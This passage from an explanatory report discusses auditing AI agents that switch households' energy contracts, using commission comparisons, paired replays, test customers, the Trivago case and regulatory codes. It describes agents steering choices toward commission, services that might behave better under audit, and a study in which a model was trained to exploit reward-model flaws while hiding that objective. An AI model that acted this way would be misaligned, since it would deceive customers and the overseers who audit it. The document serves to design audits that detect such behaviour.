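| Check each switch against the mandate | The mandate in force that day, the contract, and the times of every notice, reply and application | Switches the user never allowed |
| Recompute regret | Every tariff on sale that day, the list the agent saw, and the household's usage data | Poor choices and missing offers |
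| Compare choices with commissions | All payments and bonuses, from the suppliers as well as the company | Choices that follow the money |
| Run paired replays | A working copy of the service, with the same model and instructions | Whether the commission caused the choice |
| Send test customers | Households whose best contract the auditor already knows | A live service that differs from the copy |
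| Follow complaints and reversals | Complaints, objections, cancellations and first bills | Harm that the other steps missed |

Ordinary code can do most of the mandate check. For the Marlows, it would compare the length of the energy contract with their 12-month limit, recalculate the saving, and confirm that 14 days passed between the notice and the application. The auditor needs the mandate as it stood on the day of the switch, because the family may have changed it since.

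Companies may not keep that record for long enough. The draft *Consumer Switching Services Code* (Peerless Mountford, 2026) would require businesses that switch households' energy and water to have written authority that states its scope, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. They would have to keep these letters of authority for only two years, but contracts for six. If the Marlows disputed a switch after three years, the company might still have the contract but not the letter of authority.

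To recompute regret, the auditor needs a record of every tariff on the market as well as the offers the agent saw. Suppose the agent moves the Marlows to Offer B, at £932.50 a year, and never finds the third supplier's tariff at £872.50. Their regret is £60 a year. Of this, £11.75 comes from choosing Offer B over Offer A, and £48.25 comes from missing the cheapest tariff in the search. An auditor who had only the agent's list of offers would calculate a regret of £11.75.

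The auditor should judge each choice by the information available to the agent at the time, because a mild winter can make good advice look bad in hindsight. The sample also has to include households that the agent didn't switch. Otherwise, an agent that left everyone on a default tariff would pass the audit.

Commission records can show a suspicious pattern without proving its cause. For example, an agent might pass over a cheaper tariff in 300 of 1,000 switches, and the supplier it chose might pay more commission in 285 of those cases. If expensive tariffs usually pay more commission, honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern too. If the more expensive tariff pays more commission in 80% of the pairs the agent could have confused, honest mistakes would favour the higher-paying supplier in about 240 of the 300 cases. The 285 cases would still be suspicious, but much less so than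 they first appear.

The draft code forbids companies from prioritising suppliers "based solely on commercial arrangements" unless they label the listing as sponsored. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company that gave commission a weight of 0.5 could argue that its ranking also takes account of price.

### How an Australian court traced a ranking to payments

Trivago's website compared different booking sites' prices for the same hotel and displayed one offer in large green type. The booking sites chose how much to bid and paid Trivago for every click, while Trivago's television advertisements promised to help people find their ideal hotel "for the best price".

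The Australian competition regulator, the ACCC, took Trivago to court for misleading consumers. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) sets out the evidence in unusual detail. Each side hired a computer scientist, and both experts had documents, including source code, and data on offers in four cities on three dates. The data included offers that Trivago had filtered out because they would have earned it too little, and nobody could have collected these from the website.

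Trivago's program scored every offer using its price, the payment per click and several other factors, then put the highest-scoring offer in green. The experts agreed that a more expensive offer ranked above the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. In 95.9% of those cases, the booking site with the green offer paid Trivago more per click than the site with the cheapest offer. Most of the price differences were small, but in about 11% of listings the green offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest.

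Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, and Parkes, Trivago's expert, disagreed about whether price or payment mattered more. Bajanov trained a statistical model to predict the winning offer from the data. In that model, payment per click had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, and price had 1% at most. Parkes changed the prices and payments and reran Trivago's own formula. He found a relative importance of 46% to 60% for price and 34% to 45% for payment.

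Parkes explained the gap by describing apartments in his neighbourhood. They all rent for about the same amount, because nobody visits an overpriced one. An analysis of which apartments people choose would then suggest that natural light matters and rent doesn't. The judge accepted that the two methods measured different things and didn't choose between them, since payment was very significant even on Parkes's figures.

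Parkes also suggested that a high bid might be a sign of a better offer. In his samples, the green offer and the cheapest one often differed in extras such as free breakfast or free cancellation, and the statistically significant differences favoured the green offer. The judge wasn't persuaded. Neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes hadn't put a value on the extras. A switching company could make the same argument about suppliers that pay more commission, and an auditor should ask the company what the better service is worth in pounds.

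The Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal. In a later penalty judgment, it found that people had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that weren't the cheapest. Trivago didn't know how many of these clicks led to bookings, so the two sides estimated the extra cost to consumers from the data it did have. After allowing for cancellations, the court put that cost at about A$30 million.

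Trivago earned at least A$53 million more from those clicks than it would have if people had clicked the cheapest offers. Its penalty was smaller, at A$44.7 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*. But Trivago had to pay costs out of the extra revenue, and it bore the expense and publicity of the case.

An auditor can change the payments and run the service again, as Parkes did, even though a language model doesn't contain a scoring formula that experts can read.

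### The same traveller, two messages

In a paired replay, the auditor runs the same case twice, changing only the commission or the sales instruction, and compares the agent's choices. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) built a version of this test for travel agents that use language models.

Qwen 7B plays a travel agent instructed to maximise commission. It recommends a hotel and flight to a simulated traveller and writes a sales message. A second model, playing the traveller, reads the message and rates how well the trip seems to fit, how risky it seems, how much to trust the message, and how urgent the decision feels. It then rates the same trip after reading a plain message that gives only the price, the commission rate and any extras.

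A fixed formula turns these ratings into a decision. It subtracts the trip's price from what the trip is worth to the traveller, then adjusts the result up or down for the ratings. The traveller accepts if the total reaches a set level. The message can change the total by at most 5% of the traveller's budget. Suppose a traveller with a £1,000 budget is £5 short of accepting after the plain message. If the sales message raises the fit rating by 0.2, the formula adds 0.03 × 0.2 × £1,000, or £6, and the traveller accepts.

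Liu ran 143 pairs with each of two models as the traveller. The counts below follow from the acceptance rates and number of changed decisions Liu reports.

| Traveller's decision | Qwen 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after both messages | 69 | 87 |
| Accepted only after the sales message | 12 | 5 |
| Accepted only after the plain message | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected after both messages | 61 | 51 |
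| Increase in acceptance | 7.69 points | 3.50 points |

With Qwen, the sales message gained 12 acceptances and lost one, and 11 ÷ 143 is 7.69%. To test whether this could be chance, Liu used McNemar's exact test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision changed. If the messages were equally persuasive, each of the 13 changed decisions would be like a coin toss. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sequences of 13 tosses. Thirteen of them contain exactly 12 heads and one contains 13, so the chance of a result at least this lopsided in favour of the sales message is 14 ÷ 8,192. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives:

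p = 2 × 14 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.003

With Llama, all five changed decisions favoured the sales message. If changes were equally likely in either direction, the probability of all five going the same way would be 0.0625. This is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and five changes are too few for any result to fall below it. Liu later ran a larger sample of 270 pairs, in which all eight changes favoured the sales message (p = 0.008). This supports the first result, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because Liu added the sample after seeing the original figures.

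### What the TourMart figures can't tell us

No real person booked a trip, and all the models were small. Liu also selected trips close to the point of acceptance, where a message might change the decision. If only a tenth of real decisions were that close and messages couldn't affect the others, the average effect would fall from 7.69 points to about 0.8.

The plain message is a short template that discloses the commission rate, so some of the gap could come from its length or the disclosure rather than from salesmanship. The plain message also may not be neutral. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama gave trips described by the plain message an average fit rating of about 0.6, while Qwen's average was close to zero.

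The model playing the travel agent failed one of Liu's quality checks because 55.9% of its messages counted as refusals or hedges. A model that refused and hedged less might have had a larger effect.

The recommended trip stayed the same in both halves of each pair, which is the biggest limit for the Marlows. Liu measured whether a sales message makes a traveller more likely to accept a trip, not whether commission affects which trip the agent recommends. This measurement is useful for the Marlows' broadband, where the family decides after reading the agent's message. For their energy contract, the auditor has to let the agent search and choose again in both halves.

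### Designing replays for energy contracts

An auditor could replay real past cases with the commissions on Offer A and Offer B swapped. If every change in the agent's choice favours the offer with the higher commission, the auditor needs at least six changes for an exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. A bias that affects 1% of choices would produce six changes in about 600 cases, so a replay of 100 could easily miss it. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should run some cases twice with nothing changed to see how often the choice varies by chance.

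Counting how often an agent's choice changes doesn't show how much money it would give up. In a study by Buecheler and colleagues, six kinds of sellers' claims about products each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the extra price they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On Offer A's yearly price, that range would be £15 to £197.

An auditor can use this method to estimate the weight an agent gives to commission. Suppose Offer B pays £30 more commission than Offer A. The auditor raises B's price until the agent picks it only half the time, which happens when B costs £12 more a year than A. When the commissions are equal, the agent picks B half the time when it costs £3 more, perhaps because the agent knows the name of B's supplier. The commission therefore accounts for the other £9, and the weight is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3.

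The auditor should repeat this estimate with other commissions, because the models in the flight experiment didn't respond consistently to the size of the payment. The auditor also has to put each offer first in half the runs and examine the two halves separately. Buecheler and colleagues point out that if the halves were combined, an agent that always picks the first option would score 50% and seem to have no preference.

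### Test customers and what happens after the switch

Replays use a copy of the service that the company provides, and the company could give the auditor a version that behaves better than the one customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

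An auditor can use test customers to check a switching agent. These customers need real homes and meters, so the auditor would have to recruit volunteers. The auditor would then calculate the best contract for each volunteer and have them sign up without telling the company about the audit. If the agent gives notice before switching, volunteers can record the tariff it chose and then object, so they don't have to change supplier. This would also show whether the veto works.

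Volunteers cost far more than replays, so auditors can best use a few dozen to check whether the live service makes the same choices as the copy. They could pair some volunteers who use similar amounts of energy but let the agent read documents with different signs of wealth, since apparent wealth affected the recommendations in the flight experiment.

Complaints can reveal unwanted switches, wrong bills and lost cancellations, but rarely steering, which customers can't see in their bills. Cancellations may be a better sign of steering. If 2% of all customers cancel during the cooling-off period but 9% of those the agent moved to one supplier do, the auditor should read those cases and compare the quotes with the first bills. The auditor should also phone some customers who never reply to messages, since people who haven't noticed a switch won't complain about it or cancel it.

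### The Confidence Code

Britain already has a scheme that regularly checks energy comparison sites, Ofgem's Confidence Code. Sites join voluntarily and can advertise their accreditation if they follow its rules. Ofgem's *Decision on implementing the CMA's recommendation to remove the Whole of Market* (2018) contains a revised version of the code.

An accredited site must be independent of energy suppliers. It may take commission, but this must not influence the information it gives. It must list the cheapest tariff first unless the customer chooses another order. It must also name the suppliers that pay it, and tell Ofgem if a supplier asks it to remove a tariff the site believes is still on sale. An independent auditor examines each site every year and can ask for access to its premises and systems. Ofgem can also do its own checks and withdraw accreditation immediately after a serious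 breach.

Such access would be enough for most of the audit described here. But the code defines bias narrowly. Since July 2018, an accredited site has been allowed to show only the tariffs that earn it commission, as long as it says how much of the market it covers and links to a wider comparison tool run by Citizens Advice. Under the code, leaving out the other tariffs doesn't count as bias. A site could therefore pass every year while its customers miss the £872.50 tariff.

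Ofgem made this change because it expected suppliers to work more with comparison sites, and the sites to invest more in their energy services, if the sites no longer had to list tariffs that earned them nothing. It also cited CMA research showing that people generally use more than one site. Citizens Advice supported the change, although its research indicated that people could miss savings if they relied on one site's partial list.

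These safeguards don't suit a switching agent. The Marlows delegated the search to avoid visiting a second site, so they would probably never click the link. An accreditation scheme for agents should require the agent itself to check the wider list, and should measure regret against that list.

Annual audits are also too infrequent for software that can change overnight. The company could keep a fixed set of replays and run them whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the list of suppliers. Each year, the auditor would then check those results and add cases the company hadn't seen.

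### Preferences that outcomes don't reveal

An agent that learned in training to favour Offer A's supplier has zero regret as long as A is the cheapest offer. Swapping the commissions doesn't change its choice, so it passes both tests.

An auditor can catch this by swapping the suppliers' names or raising A's price in a replay, but only if the auditor thinks of the right change. Nobody can test every combination, and an agent might behave differently only for customers who pay by a certain method, or only when a message seems to come from a real household.

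*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, describes how Anthropic studied the problem in 2025 by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking teams to find it. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the programs that score models' answers, and not to admit to this objective. One invented flaw was that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong.

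Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and could search its training data. They used a mix of conversations with the model, analysis of its internal workings and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed to find the objective.

Four teams are too few to establish how much each kind of access helped. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data included documents that explicitly described the invented flaws. A company that accidentally trained an agent to favour one supplier wouldn't have such a document. Still, the result suggests that talking to an agent may not be enough to audit it.

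Access to the training data might help an auditor check how the agent treats the supplier of Offer A. The auditor could count how often each supplier was the best choice in the training cases, notice that this one nearly always was, and design replays in which another supplier is the best choice.

### Who could do the audit

The switching company has the logs and can easily run replays, but it has an interest in the result. A paid outside auditor is more independent, although the company may choose the auditor and can end the contract. Consumer groups such as Which? can send test customers without anyone's permission, but they can't demand commission records.

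The draft switching code would allow random audits as well as annual ones. Companies that broke the rules could face suspension or removal, and an adjudicator could award a customer up to £10,000. But a company can avoid all of this by not joining. Ofgem also still describes the Confidence Code as voluntary.

The Energy Independence Bill would let Ofgem regulate energy intermediaries whether or not they had joined a code. Ofgem is also considering requiring them to be authorised. For its current review, it planned to collect data from suppliers as well as intermediaries. An audit of commissions should also collect data from both, because a payment missing from the switching company's records might still appear in the supplier's.

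The CMA can act in any consumer market. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and fine that company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. This should be quicker than the Trivago case, where the conduct began in 2016 and the penalty came in 2022.

The Marlows' agent would still fall under several regulators. Ofgem covers their energy, Ofcom their broadband, and the Financial Conduct Authority their insurance and savings. If each audited only its own market, none would see that the agent was behaving well on energy and making up the lost income on insurance.

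The company that makes the underlying model may be the hardest to audit. Ofgem's review defines intermediaries as companies that act for customers to find and arrange energy contracts. A developer that only supplies a language model to a switching company doesn't obviously fit that definition. If it falls outside, Ofgem could obtain the switching company's instructions, logs and commission records, but would have no right to the weights or training data that the successful teams used in Anthropic's exercise.
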